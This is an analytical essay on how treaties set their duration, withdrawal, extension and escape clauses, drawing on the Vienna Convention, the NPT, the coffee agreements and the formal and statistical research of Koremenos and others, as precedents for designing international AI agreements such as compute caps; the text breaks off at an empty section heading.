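# Treaty duration, withdrawal and indefinite extension as precedents for AI agreements

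## How treaties set their length and their exits

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Its main articles set out the obligations, such as a ban on a weapon or a quota on exports. Its "final clauses" set out how states join, when the treaty takes effect, how long it lasts and how a party may leave. Some treaties have no end date, while others expire after a set number of years unless the parties extend them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970 for a term of 25 years, and its parties made it permanent in 1995.

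In *Terminating Treaties* (2012), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer treats withdrawal clauses as insurance. A government that can leave if an agreement turns out badly will join more readily, and may accept deeper commitments once it has joined. But a state can also threaten to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who fear this have less reason to invest in complying themselves.

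Some draft AI agreements call for limits with no end date, such as a permanent cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Others would keep limits in place until the parties have met certain safety conditions, and nobody can say when that will be. Governments may well resist permanent limits in a field that changes within months. A short treaty is easier to accept, but it may expire while the danger remains, and replacing it could require new legislative approval, which in the United States takes two thirds of the senators present. The practical question is whether an AI agreement could start out temporary and become permanent without being ratified again.

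### The life of a treaty

Negotiators first adopt a text, and representatives of the states then sign it. Where a treaty requires ratification, signature does not yet bind a state to its terms. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the IAEA, the international agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites, describes signature as expressing a willingness to continue the treaty-making process. However, Article 18 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, at least until it makes clear that it will not join. The convention has been in force since 1980 and supplies most of the general rules on treaties.

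Ratification is the formal act by which a state tells the other states that it consents to be bound by a treaty. Legislatures usually have to approve first, and newspapers often call that approval "ratification" too. Strictly speaking, the US Senate gives its "advice and consent" and the president ratifies.

A treaty enters into force when it meets the conditions in its text. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* gives examples of these conditions. The statute of the International Criminal Court needed ratification by any sixty states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by every state on an annexed list, so any one of them can prevent it from taking effect. It has never entered into force.

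Parties to a treaty in force may meet to review it, sometimes at regular conferences, but a review does not itself change the text. Changing the obligations takes an amendment, and most treaties bind a party to an amendment only if that party accepts it. An extension is narrower because it can change only the end date. Drafters sometimes combine an extension with a chance to change the obligations. Under the Food Aid Convention of 1999, members could revisit the size of their commitments before each extension began.

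A state that wants to leave a treaty gives notice and then waits. Notice periods of six or twelve months are the most common, according to Helfer, and some treaties also rule out any notice during the first few years. Until the notice takes effect, the state remains bound by all its obligations under the treaty, and it stays answerable afterwards for breaches committed during the notice period. It can also take back its notice, as South Africa and the Gambia both did after giving notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*).

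Most treaties let a state leave without giving reasons. Arms control treaties are the main exception. Their standard withdrawal clause, the supreme-interests clause, lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must describe those events to the other parties, but it is generally the sole judge of whether they justify leaving.

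When a treaty expires, Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases the parties from performing it any further. Expiry does not affect rights and legal situations that the treaty has already created, or duties under customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from the consistent practice of states.

### The rules of the Vienna Convention

States may write almost any exit rule they like into a treaty. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty may end, or a party may leave, in the way the text provides. Either may also happen "at any time" with the consent of all the parties, so even a treaty of unlimited duration can end. Two governments can agree to this fairly easily, but among a hundred or more, a single refusal prevents termination by consent.

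Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision on ending or leaving them. The presumption is that no state may withdraw. A state that wants to leave must prove that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice.

By Helfer's account, this wording was an uneasy compromise. In the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the draft, Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed in 1957 that such treaties should last indefinitely, with a few exceptions. Humphrey Waldock, who took over the work, preferred to sort treaties by type. His 1963 draft let states leave trade agreements and alliances, but it listed disarmament treaties, along with boundary and peace treaties, among those that continue indefinitely. The drafters disagreed over the list, and it was left out of the final text. The vague reference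 to a treaty's "nature" remains, so governments would have to argue over the nature of any AI agreement that had no exit clause.

The presumption has some force in practice. In August 1997 North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. According to the UN handbook *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), the Secretary-General, who receives such notices, concluded that the drafters had left the clause out deliberately and that North Korea could withdraw only if every other party agreed. Thirteen governments objected in writing. North Korea seems to have given way, since it submitted its overdue report under the covenant in 2000. Drafters have not gone further than omitting an exit clause, however. Helfer wrote in 2019 that he knew of no international instrument that expressly prohibits withdrawal.

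Under Article 62, a state may not rely on a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty unless the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Even then, it may not do so if the treaty establishes a boundary or if its own breach caused the change.

In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that a fundamental change of circumstances can justify ending a treaty only in exceptional cases. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint project on the Danube for electricity, flood control and navigation. In May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end in six days. It argued, among other things, that the political situation had changed profoundly, that the project had become less profitable and that environmental knowledge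 had grown. The Vienna Convention did not directly apply, because both states had ratified it only after 1977, but the Court treated Article 62 as largely a statement of customary law. It rejected all three arguments. The political conditions of 1977 had not been an essential basis of consent to a plan for dams and power, and lower profits did not transform the obligations radically enough. The Court did not regard the new environmental knowledge as "completely unforeseen", and the treaty had articles that let the parties take such knowledge into account.

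A government that wished to leave an AI agreement because the technology had outrun expectations would probably fail the same test, because every negotiator would have foreseen rapid change. Its case would be even weaker if the text included a procedure for adjusting technical limits, which would be sensible on other grounds. The remaining route is Article 60, which lets parties suspend or terminate a treaty after another party's material breach, but this doesn't help a state whose partners are all complying. A government that wants a way out should therefore get one written into the text.

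### Ending, leaving and lapsing

*Termination* ends a treaty for every party, while *withdrawal* ends it only for the party that leaves. If a treaty has only two parties, the withdrawal of one also terminates it. A treaty among many states normally continues after one withdraws. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it continues even if membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force, unless its text provides otherwise.

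A single obligation can also expire while the rest of the treaty stays in force. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had no end date, but the right to on-site inspections lasted only thirteen years. Inspections stopped in 2001, and the missile ban stayed in force until 2019. Drafters have to arrange this in advance. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party that exercises a right of withdrawal must leave the whole treaty, unless the text provides otherwise or the parties agree. By default, a state could not withdraw from the compute cap in an AI agreement and keep its seat on the agreement's inspection body.

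### Four designs

Four designs account for most of the variety in treaty length. They differ in their default, meaning what happens if nobody acts, and in who has to act to change it.

| Design | Default | Who must act to change it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited duration with a withdrawal clause | The treaty continues | One party, to leave; all parties, to end it | Anti-personnel mine ban convention, 1997 |
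| Fixed term followed by an extension decision | Usually, the treaty ends on its date | The parties or their council, by the vote in the extension clause | International Coffee Agreement, 2000 |
| Automatic renewal | The treaty continues for another period | A party, or a set majority, that objects before the deadline | Genocide Convention, 1948 |
| Fixed term that only a new agreement can prolong | The treaty ends on its date | Every state that is to remain bound | US–Soviet interim agreement on strategic arms, 1972 |

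The mine ban convention combines unlimited duration with easy exit. Any party may leave on six months' notice if it explains its reasons. But if it is fighting a war when the six months run out, it must wait until the war ends, so a government cannot leave when it would most want to.

Extension clauses let an existing body decide whether to prolong a treaty. The council of the coffee agreement could extend it beyond September 2007 by a special majority. The committee that ran the Food Aid Convention used a similar power in June 2002 and June 2003, adding three years in all. These clauses often cap the total extension. The coffee council could add no more than six years, and the parties to New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, could add no more than five to the original ten. After that, only a new agreement can prolong the treaty. The NPT's parties were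 able to use its extension clause to make the treaty permanent only because the clause had no cap.

Under automatic renewal, a treaty continues if its parties do nothing. The Genocide Convention first ran for ten years and has since renewed every five years for each party that has not given notice of withdrawal at least six months before the current period ends. This resembles unlimited duration with a right of withdrawal, except that a state can leave only at the end of a period. The Genocide Convention also ends for everyone if withdrawals bring the number of parties below sixteen.

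A fixed term with no extension clause gives a legislature the most control, because the state must consent again to remain bound after the term ends. Under Articles 39 and 40 of the Vienna Convention, an agreement to amend a treaty follows the ordinary rules for concluding one, unless the treaty provides otherwise, and does not bind a party that stays out of it. A new agreement to prolong an AI treaty with thirty members might therefore keep only twenty of them. If the original treaty has an extension clause, a state that ratifies it accepts in advance whatever the clause allows the parties to decide. This acceptance is enough between states, but a country's own constitution may still require another vote at home.

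Real treaties mix these designs, and any of them can include a withdrawal clause. The NPT has a supreme-interests clause, which the 1995 decision left in place. "Permanent" in this context means only that the treaty has no end date, so members may still be able to leave.

### What evidence there is

No binding AI treaty has yet run to its end date, so the evidence for any of these designs is indirect. Formal models can show when a fixed term should suit a state better than permanence, given assumptions about what the state knows and fears, but not that governments reason that way. Statistical studies of treaty samples can show which clauses are common and in which fields. These samples are less applicable to AI than their size suggests because, as Helfer notes, a large majority of the treaties in one widely cited sample have only two parties.

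Archives provide more direct evidence of motive. The negotiating record of the NPT can show which governments wanted a limited term, what they feared and what they accepted in exchange, but it covers only one treaty. Case histories can show what states did when a treaty reached its end date or a partner withdrew. There is little research of this kind. In 2012 Helfer could point to only two notable studies of how treaties reach the end of their terms, one on coffee agreements and the other on the NPT. The famous cases also tend to be the dramatic ones, because a treaty that was renewed without incident for decades gives historians little to write about.

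Domestic law determines whether an extension needs a new vote at home, so constitutional texts and past practice are better evidence on this question than treaty statistics. The answer can differ between two parties to the same agreement. The draft AI agreements show what their drafters want and how carefully they have thought about the end date, but not what governments would sign.

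## Formal theory: when states prefer a fixed term

When a treaty's fixed term runs out, the parties must negotiate again, and any of them may decide not to. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) tries to explain why states accept this drawback. Governments often sign a treaty without knowing which of them will gain most from it. If the treaty is temporary, they can find out by experience and then correct a lopsided result. Koremenos compares agreements to what economists call experience goods, whose quality buyers learn only by using them.

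### The learning model

Two states are considering an agreement. Without one, each gets an outcome in every period that varies around a known average. The outcome could be national income or some measure of security. The agreement adds a total gain, g, and both states know how large it is. State 1 expects to receive m of it and state 2 expects the rest, but the true division differs from the expected one by an amount e. Chance fixes e once, at signing, and it then stays the same. Over and above its usual average, each state receives in a given period:

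State 1: m + e + u₁

State 2: g − (m + e) + u₂

The terms u₁ and u₂, which Koremenos calls noise, are fluctuations that change every period and have nothing to do with the agreement. Neither state can observe e directly, because each sees only its own total and the other's. Suppose two states start a joint research venture and national income in one of them is $50 billion higher than expected. Some of the increase may come from the venture and some from a good harvest. The states cannot separate the two using one year's figures, but they roughly can with several years' figures.

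The states first bargain over the expected division. They then choose between no agreement, one agreement that covers both periods, and a one-period agreement with renegotiation at the end. After the first period, they use the outcomes to revise their estimate of e. If they chose the short agreement, they incur a renegotiation cost and adjust the terms so that each again expects its original share. If they chose the long one, the terms stand, although either state can renege, at a cost, and seek a new deal. In the version with more than two periods, states choose between a permanent agreement and a fixed term followed by a permanent agreement. Koremenos's main case is the NPT.

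Most of her assumptions rule out an easier solution. If states could write a contract that covered every contingency, they would have nothing to renegotiate. If renegotiation were free, they would do it whenever they learned something, and all agreements would be short. If reneging were free, they would sign permanent treaties and break them whenever they wanted better terms. States must also be risk averse, meaning they prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 8 or 2. Otherwise they would not mind an uncertain division and would choose a permanent agreement to avoid a second negotiation. The remaining assumptions are that states care about the future, are uncertain about it, and start with the same beliefs, which they revise by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

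The model predicts that states are more likely to choose a fixed term when the division of gains is more uncertain, because they have more to correct later. It also predicts that more noise makes them more likely to choose a permanent agreement, because they will learn less from experience. If they choose a fixed term despite the noise, they will make it longer to give themselves time to learn. Koremenos mentions in a footnote that greater uncertainty also makes states more likely to sign nothing at all.

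### A worked example

Suppose an agreement between two states yields 10 in each of two periods. The split will turn out to be either 8 and 2 or 2 and 8, with equal probability, so each state expects 5 on average. Each state's utility, the value it places on its share, is the square root of that share. A state therefore loses more utility by getting 2 instead of 5 than it gains by getting 8 instead of 5, which makes it risk averse.

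The first period is the same under both designs, so only the second matters. Under the long agreement, each state has an even chance of a utility of √8 or √2, which averages about 2.12. A guaranteed share of 4.5 would give it the same utility. Under the short agreement, the parties see the true split after one period and reset it to 5 and 5. If renegotiating reduces each side's share by c, each ends up with 5 − c. Both states therefore prefer the short agreement if c is less than 0.5.

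If the possible split is 9 and 1, the average of √9 and √1 is 2, which equals the utility of a certain 4. The limit on c rises to 1, so the states will put up with twice the cost. For the effect of noise, go back to the split of 8 and 2 and suppose that the parties learn the truth only half the time. They pay c in any case, but when they have learned nothing they cannot correct the terms, and the uneven split continues. Renegotiation now pays only if

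½√(5 − c) + ¼√(8 − c) + ¼√(2 − c)

is greater than the 2.12 they would get from the long agreement. This holds for c below about 0.23, less than half the original limit.

Koremenos ran simulations with a cube-root utility function, in which e could be −2, 0 or 2. As she raised the chance of each nonzero value from 0.3 to 0.5, the better choice switched from the long agreement to the renegotiated one. When she held those chances at 0.3 and added noise, it switched the other way. But expected utility stayed between about 5.40 and 5.44 under both designs, compared with 5.1 to 5.2 with no agreement. With these numbers, reaching an agreement matters several times more than picking the right duration. Koremenos adds that a badly chosen duration can do much more harm than this, because states may then renege or never sign.

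In practice, the cost of renegotiating a treaty includes getting the result through legislatures, and a second ratification fight could easily push that cost over the limit. Extending the treaty under its own clause may avoid that fight, but the states in Koremenos's model change the terms after the trial period, whereas a bare extension changes only the end date. In the example, it would prolong the split of 8 and 2, and the state receiving 2 could only threaten to vote against it, which may win it some side concession. To get the full benefit of a trial period, the drafters of an AI agreement would also need a way to adjust its terms when it is extended.

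The argument also depends on e staying the same, since waiting to learn from experience is worthwhile only if the lessons will still hold later. Where shocks recur, Koremenos expects a series of fixed terms with renegotiation in between. Where there are also many parties, renegotiation becomes burdensome, and she expects states to let an institution adjust the terms, as they have done with the International Monetary Fund. An AI agreement would involve both stable and changing unknowns. A few years of practice could show whether inspections leak commercial secrets. But no trial period can settle how much computing power it takes to build a dangerous system, because the amount will keep changing as algorithms improve. This favors making the institution permanent after a trial while keeping its technical limits adjustable.

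### Risk, cost and the coffee agreements

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) extended the theory to states' attitudes to risk. It predicts that states use fixed terms more as uncertainty and relative risk aversion increase, and less as the cost of renegotiating increases. Relative risk aversion measures how much a state dislikes gambling with a given fraction of what it has. In the example, a more cautious state whose utility is the logarithm of its share would value the gamble on 8 or 2 at only 4 and would pay up to 1 to renegotiate, while a state indifferent to risk would pay nothing. Koremenos tested these predictions on a random sample of treaties, and the results supported them.

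In models of other kinds of agreement, cautious states do not always gain from learning. *International Environmental Agreements with Uncertainty, Learning and Risk Aversion* (2014) includes both learning and risk aversion in a model of how countries form environmental agreements. In that model, learning can help agreements succeed if risk aversion is below a threshold, but does harm above it.

The coffee agreements are the best illustration of Koremenos's theory outside arms control. In 1962 exporting countries accepted quotas designed to raise and stabilize the price of coffee, and importing countries agreed to enforce them. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant position, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Koremenos argued in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) that this fight over shares would have been intractable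 without a limited term. With one, each side could accept the quotas for a few years and then renegotiate them. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the first agreement to 30.8 percent in the last.

The United States had its own reason to want a limited term. It joined because it feared that unstable coffee prices would wreck Latin American economies during the Cold War, and Koremenos thinks it quite likely that it would have refused to join a cartel indefinitely. She counts the end of the arrangement as a success because it was no longer needed: prices had stabilized, Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War was over.

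Other studies view the end of the coffee agreement less favorably. Pichop and Kemegue (2005), in *International Coffee Agreement*, concluded that it adapted to change for a time but failed because its membership was incomplete and its members had conflicting aims. Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, estimated that it raised prices 75 percent above the level that competition among exporters would have produced, moving about $12 billion a year from consumers to exporting countries. Igami attributes four-fifths of the fall in prices after 1989 to the lapse of the agreement. The exporters still needed the agreement when it lapsed, so whether the end of a fixed-term treaty counts as a success depends a good deal on which parties still need it.

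### When learning ends an agreement

In Koremenos's model, states can write better terms once they learn who is gaining. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements whose terms cannot be changed and which either side may leave at any moment without penalty. The agreement favors exactly one of two parties, but neither knows which. Only the favored party receives rewards, which arrive at random, for example as rulings in its favor when a dispute comes up. The first reward therefore reveals which party the agreement favors.

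Suppose the two parties are alike, and that being favored is worth 10 a year on average while staying outside the agreement is worth 2. Each party will take part as long as it sees at least a 20 percent chance of being favored. After the first ruling, the losing party sees no chance of being favored, so it leaves. Every agreement of this kind eventually ends. If the agreement also benefits the wider public while it lasts, slow rulings and vague language can improve welfare, because they keep both parties hopeful. Bowen and colleagues give the example of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, a final court for trade disputes, which the United States disabled in 2019 after a run of losses.

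The two models differ in what a disappointed state can do. Information about who is gaining is useful when that state can wait for a scheduled renegotiation, but dangerous when it can only accept the terms or leave. An AI agreement with rigid terms and an easy exit would give states only those last two options, so publishing detailed figures on who benefits could make the agreement end sooner.

### Long horizons and rising powers

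Permanence may also make a treaty harder to conclude. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) describes cooperation as a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem. States must first agree on one of many possible deals, each of which suits some states better than others. They must then enforce it in a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, where each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Earlier theorists had stressed that enforcement is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because the threat of retaliation carries more weight. Fearon agrees, but adds that a long future also raises the stakes of the initial bargain.

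Suppose a state values each year's benefits at 90 percent of the previous year's. An extra unit of benefit every year is then worth about 4 units to it over a five-year term, and 10 if the treaty lasts forever. The state therefore has reason to hold out much longer for that extra benefit in a permanent treaty, and both sides may delay an agreement they both want.

Koremenos's practical answer is planned renegotiation, which makes the first division of gains less important. It need not weaken enforcement, since states can still punish an early violation by refusing to cooperate later. She adds the condition that the parties must be likely enough to continue, and acknowledges that the United States dropped out of the coffee agreement at the end of a term. Some of the hard bargaining may also just move to the renewal date.

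States may disagree about duration because they expect their strength to change. Meyer (2010) argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that when a rising state accepts a treaty that is hard to leave, it gives up the better terms it could otherwise expect later. Before joining, it will often ask for a larger share of the benefits or for an easier exit. That might mean a withdrawal clause, a sunset clause (which ends the commitment on a set date), or a less binding legal form. The African coffee producers fit this description well.

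Meyer's reasoning poses a problem for AI agreements, because two governments could each expect to be ahead in ten years. Both would then ask for easy exits, and the agreement would be at risk if even one of them were right. More encouragingly, Meyer thinks the same analysis helps explain why weak agreements often develop into more constraining ones, as a temporary AI agreement would have to do.

### Escape clauses as insurance

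An escape clause lets a state temporarily suspend some of its obligations without leaving or breaking the treaty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, see such clauses as a response to domestic politics. A government that opens its markets cannot know how strongly its industries will press for protection in five years. If it has no lawful way to give in occasionally, it may have to abandon the whole agreement when the pressure becomes severe.

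Using an escape clause has to impose some burden. If it imposes none, governments will use the clause constantly and the treaty will achieve little. If the burden is too heavy, they will break the treaty instead. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which preceded the World Trade Organization, a country that invoked the main escape clause had to negotiate compensation for the exporters it harmed or face equivalent retaliation. The other members tolerated the suspension of its commitments because they might need to suspend their own.

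Rosendorff and Milner also think escape clauses ease Fearon's problem, since the initial division matters less if a state can depart from it later. They regard sunset clauses and planned renegotiation as less efficient ways to get the same flexibility, because the states have to bargain over the whole system again.

An escape clause works for trade because a government can raise a tariff for two years and then lower it. But a government that suspended a compute cap for two years could train a prohibited system and would still have it when the cap resumed. Rosendorff and Milner note that the US–Soviet strategic arms agreements (SALT) contain no escape clause. In an AI agreement, an escape clause seems reasonable for reporting deadlines or financial contributions, but not for the central limit.

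### The critique of rational design

Koremenos's prediction about uncertainty is also part of a larger project, Rational Design, which treats the features of international institutions as deliberate solutions to problems of cooperation. The project produced eight case studies and sixteen conjectures. Its concluding article, *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001), reported that nearly 70 percent of the findings strongly supported the conjectures and about 11 percent strongly contradicted them. Five of the studies supported the conjecture that flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world, and none opposed it.

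Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, was not persuaded that this was a satisfactory explanation. The framework did not explicitly discuss what states want. It gave one paragraph to differences in their capabilities, even though conflicts over distribution came up in six of the eight case studies and earlier scholars had expected power to decide such conflicts. It covered only negotiated institutions, not those that strong states impose. It also did not compare its explanations with older ones.

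Duffield's complaint about power applies to treaty duration. A limited term may reflect uncertainty that all the parties share, or it may show only that the strongest party wanted to be free to leave. The 1962 coffee agreement is consistent with both explanations, and Koremenos's own account of American motives gives some support to the second. The legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate may also matter, as *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues.

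Wendt's *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001), published in the same journal issue as the project, raised a different objection, that states sometimes choose what seems proper instead of what serves them best. For instance, it is hard to see what interest is served by giving landlocked states a say in the law of the sea. Wendt also warned that explaining past choices does not tell designers what to do next. A finding that states usually choose fixed terms under uncertainty would not show that a fixed term is wise for an AI agreement.

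Koremenos and colleagues, the organizers, had already conceded that power needed a fuller analysis. They had decided not to ask contributors to test the conjectures against rival theories, because they thought evidence could support or refute a conjecture without that comparison. *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time* (2003), a reply to Duffield, defended the project's limits as deliberate, since the project concerned only explicit and observable arrangements. This is a fair answer on scope, and an AI treaty would certainly be explicit, but it is weaker on power, because two explanations that predict the same clause can only be told apart by comparing them.

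Single cases are also hard to use as support for the theory. Koremenos says that treaties are rarely broken partly because states choose their durations well, and that the coffee agreements ended because they had done their job. If treaties that survive and treaties that lapse both count in the theory's favor, it is not obvious which case history would count against it. She does say, however, that the NPT case can show her first prediction to be plausible but cannot test it. A test would have to compare many treaties, some with high uncertainty and some with low.

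### Irreversible violations and shifting power

Learning is safe in these models because a state that loses something to cheating in the first period can retaliate in the second, and if renegotiation fails, the parties return to where they would have been without an agreement. With AI, a single violation might be irreversible. If a party used the trial period to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, and then lost control of it, there might be no second period in which to punish anyone. A party could also build a superintelligence and lose control of it if the term ran out with no replacement. States may also spend a fixed term preparing for its end.

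In the worked example, a small risk that renegotiation fails can change whether states prefer a fixed term. Suppose renegotiation does not itself reduce either side's payoff, but may collapse and leave both with zero. Resetting the split to 5 and 5 raises each side's utility from about 2.12 to 2.24, so a chance of collapse slightly above 5 percent cancels the gain. If collapse meant catastrophe instead of zero, a much smaller chance would be enough. Only the risk that the end date adds should be counted, since states can also violate a permanent treaty or withdraw from it. If states refuse to sign a permanent treaty, a temporary one may still be the safest option available.

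Governments may also learn very little about rare disasters from a trial period. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that a treaty's inspections prevent every catastrophic violation or that they leave a 1 percent chance of one each year. Ten years without a catastrophe should raise its confidence in the inspections only from 50 to about 53 percent. A calm decade would not prove that the treaty works or that it was unnecessary. In Koremenos's terms, this is a very noisy environment, which favors a long first term or permanence from the start.

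The 2001 model also holds bargaining power constant, so the parties always return to the division they first expected. Koremenos did this mainly for simplicity, but she also observed that the gains from many agreements are small compared with a national economy, and that states with many agreements tend to gain from some and lose from others. The assumption is more plausible for a research venture than for AI, where the gains made under an agreement might decide who is stronger when it comes up for renewal. Suppose that the state receiving 8 is strong enough by then to keep 7 and leave the other 3, instead of returning to 5 each. Renegotiation is then worthwhile only if it costs each side less than about 0.28, down from 0.5. If the stronger state concedes nothing, there is no point in renegotiating. Koremenos says that allowing for such shifts would lead risk-averse states to forgo renegotiation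 in more cases.

A year later, Koremenos (2002) took up the problem in *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?*, which presented a theory of duration that allows for unpredictable shocks to relative power, again with coffee as the main case. She argued that carefully chosen provisions can help states account for these shocks. But the coffee quotas shifted gradually, over two decades, and Brazil still needed the other exporters at the end, whereas a state with a decisive lead in AI might not need the other parties. Before signing, when neither side knows who will be ahead, both would accept a rule that evens out the gains later. Once they know, the leader has no reason to agree to one. Any rule for adjusting the terms when the treaty becomes permanent therefore has to go into the original text.

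## Statistical studies of treaty samples

Koremenos's learning model predicts that states will choose fixed terms more often when they are unsure who will gain from an agreement. Fearon's bargaining model predicts that states will take longer to conclude a permanent agreement. These are claims about tendencies, so testing them requires data on many agreements. Most tests use the United Nations Treaty Series, the public register where UN members must file their treaties. Other studies use the register to count how often states leave treaties and examine how their partners react.

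### How common fixed terms are

Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the register. They cover economics, the environment, human rights and security, and date from 1925 to 2004, with more than two-thirds from 1970 to 1999. One set of coders recorded the clauses in each agreement, and another judged what problem the states had been trying to solve. If one set had done both, a coder who saw a five-year term might have been more inclined to judge the subject uncertain.

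More than half of the agreements have a fixed term, including over 80 percent of those on economics and just over half of those on the environment. Koremenos notes that these figures seem to contradict the assumption of many scholars that states make their promises credible by limiting their own future choices. The average agreement allows withdrawal but has no escape clause and creates no new intergovernmental body.

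The coders classed an agreement as highly uncertain if they could argue either that changes or shocks might substantially alter the division of gains over time, or that there was great uncertainty about how the agreement would work in practice. Sixty percent of the sample met this standard. An AI agreement would meet it on both grounds. Koremenos describes the support for her prediction as strong, and the results are statistically significant, which means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A negotiator cannot infer from this significance how many of these agreements would have been permanent if their subjects had been more predictable.

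A random sample of 234 agreements can estimate a share such as 60 percent to within about 6 points either way, which is good enough for most purposes but less helpful for a narrow category. Many of the American security agreements in the sample carry out a 1951 law on aid to allies. Arms control agreements are different in kind, and 63 percent of the disarmament agreements give international organizations a formal part in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of the other security agreements. An average over all security agreements would therefore be a poor guide to the length of a compute cap.

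Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam reanalyzed the question in *Design in Context* (2014) and found that earlier treaties between the same states also affect the design of new ones. This complicates the original result about uncertainty, because on a new subject such as AI, states usually face uncertainty and have few earlier treaties. If governments choose a short term for an AI agreement, it may be hard to tell whether they chose it because they could not foresee how the technology would develop or because they had never worked together on it.

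### Fixed terms and the length of negotiations

*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) tests the argument that states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. In a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with a fixed term or an otherwise short expected life. Bearce and colleagues conclude that negotiators face a choice between a quicker agreement and a potentially more durable one.

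The result fits Fearon's model, but the fixed term may account for only part of the difference. Researchers have also linked the length of negotiations to the number of parties, the depth of the commitments and worries about carrying them out. A government may want permanence on the same subjects it considers important enough to argue over for years. Statistical controls can remove such influences only if researchers have measured them.

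Still, even part of this difference would be valuable for AI. Suppose a permanent agreement would take four years to negotiate and a five-year agreement would take two. The five-year agreement would bring limits into force two years earlier. If the parties waited until it expired to start negotiating a replacement, and that took another two years, they would lose the time they had gained.

An extension clause could prevent that gap, but it might also reduce the initial saving. Fearon's argument depends on how long states expect the terms to last, not on the duration written in the treaty. If a majority can make a five-year treaty permanent without changing its terms, a cautious government will bargain over it almost as if it were permanent from the start. The parties would probably keep more of the saving if the clause let them revise the terms when they extended the treaty. Requiring each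 party's consent to an extension would have a similar effect, but it would let any state refuse.

### Withdrawal clauses and notice periods

Koremenos and Nau examined 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental, in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Agreements that faced enforcement problems, where each state gains by cheating, tended to have longer notice periods for withdrawal. One reason is that an early departure reduces the remaining members' benefits. A compute cap creates this kind of enforcement problem, so an AI agreement that followed the pattern would have a fairly long notice period.

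It is less clear whether governments would join such an agreement. If withdrawal clauses work as insurance, an easier exit should attract more members. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, collected 619 environmental agreements with three or more parties, signed between 1994 and 2014. About 34 percent require exactly twelve months' notice, just over a quarter require less, and about 2 percent require more. The remaining 36 percent or so set no notice period, and some of these may not permit withdrawal at all.

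They then modeled which agreements each state signed between 2004 and 2014. The model accounts for popular agreements tending to attract more members, and controls for factors such as the subject and the strength of the obligations. The odds of a state signing were roughly 8 to 11 times as high for agreements requiring more than twelve months' notice as for those requiring exactly twelve. Compared with the same twelve-month group, the odds were about 85 percent lower for agreements with shorter notice and about half as high for those with no notice period.

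The large figure for long notice periods is fragile because it rests on only about a dozen agreements (2 percent of 619), and a few that were popular for other reasons could account for it. Peacock and colleagues found that long notice periods were associated with fewer signatures instead of more when they ran the model on the years from 1994 to 2004. They suggest that the effect changed over time, but it seems at least as likely that a dozen agreements are too few to give a stable answer. The lower odds for short notice come from a much larger group of agreements and are some evidence against the idea that drafters can always attract members by making it easier to leave.

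States were also more likely to sign agreements with familiar clauses. A state that had signed four earlier agreements with the same notice period had about twice the odds of signing another as a state that had signed only one. Peacock and colleagues attribute this partly to governments' expert advisers, who confirm their own past advice when they approve a familiar clause. They expect the effect to be weaker when the stakes are high, because governments then think harder about each clause. A standard clause might slightly reduce argument in an AI negotiation, but it is unlikely to determine which states join.

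Voting rules also affect the demand for exit. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, covers international organizations created between 1945 and 2014 and finds withdrawal clauses more often in those that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that require unanimity. They argue that a state without a veto fears being outvoted later, so it asks for a right to leave before it agrees to join. If a majority of the parties can extend an AI treaty indefinitely, the states that expect to be in the minority have good reason to insist on a right to withdraw.

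In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) reviewed handbooks of treaty clauses and found one type that allows withdrawal only on a single occasion, which the text defines by a date or an event. In an AI agreement, that event could be the decision to make the treaty permanent. A state that had accepted a trial period but not an indefinite commitment could then leave without claiming an emergency, and the states that stayed would know who their long-term partners were. The risk is that several important states would leave together.

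### How often states leave

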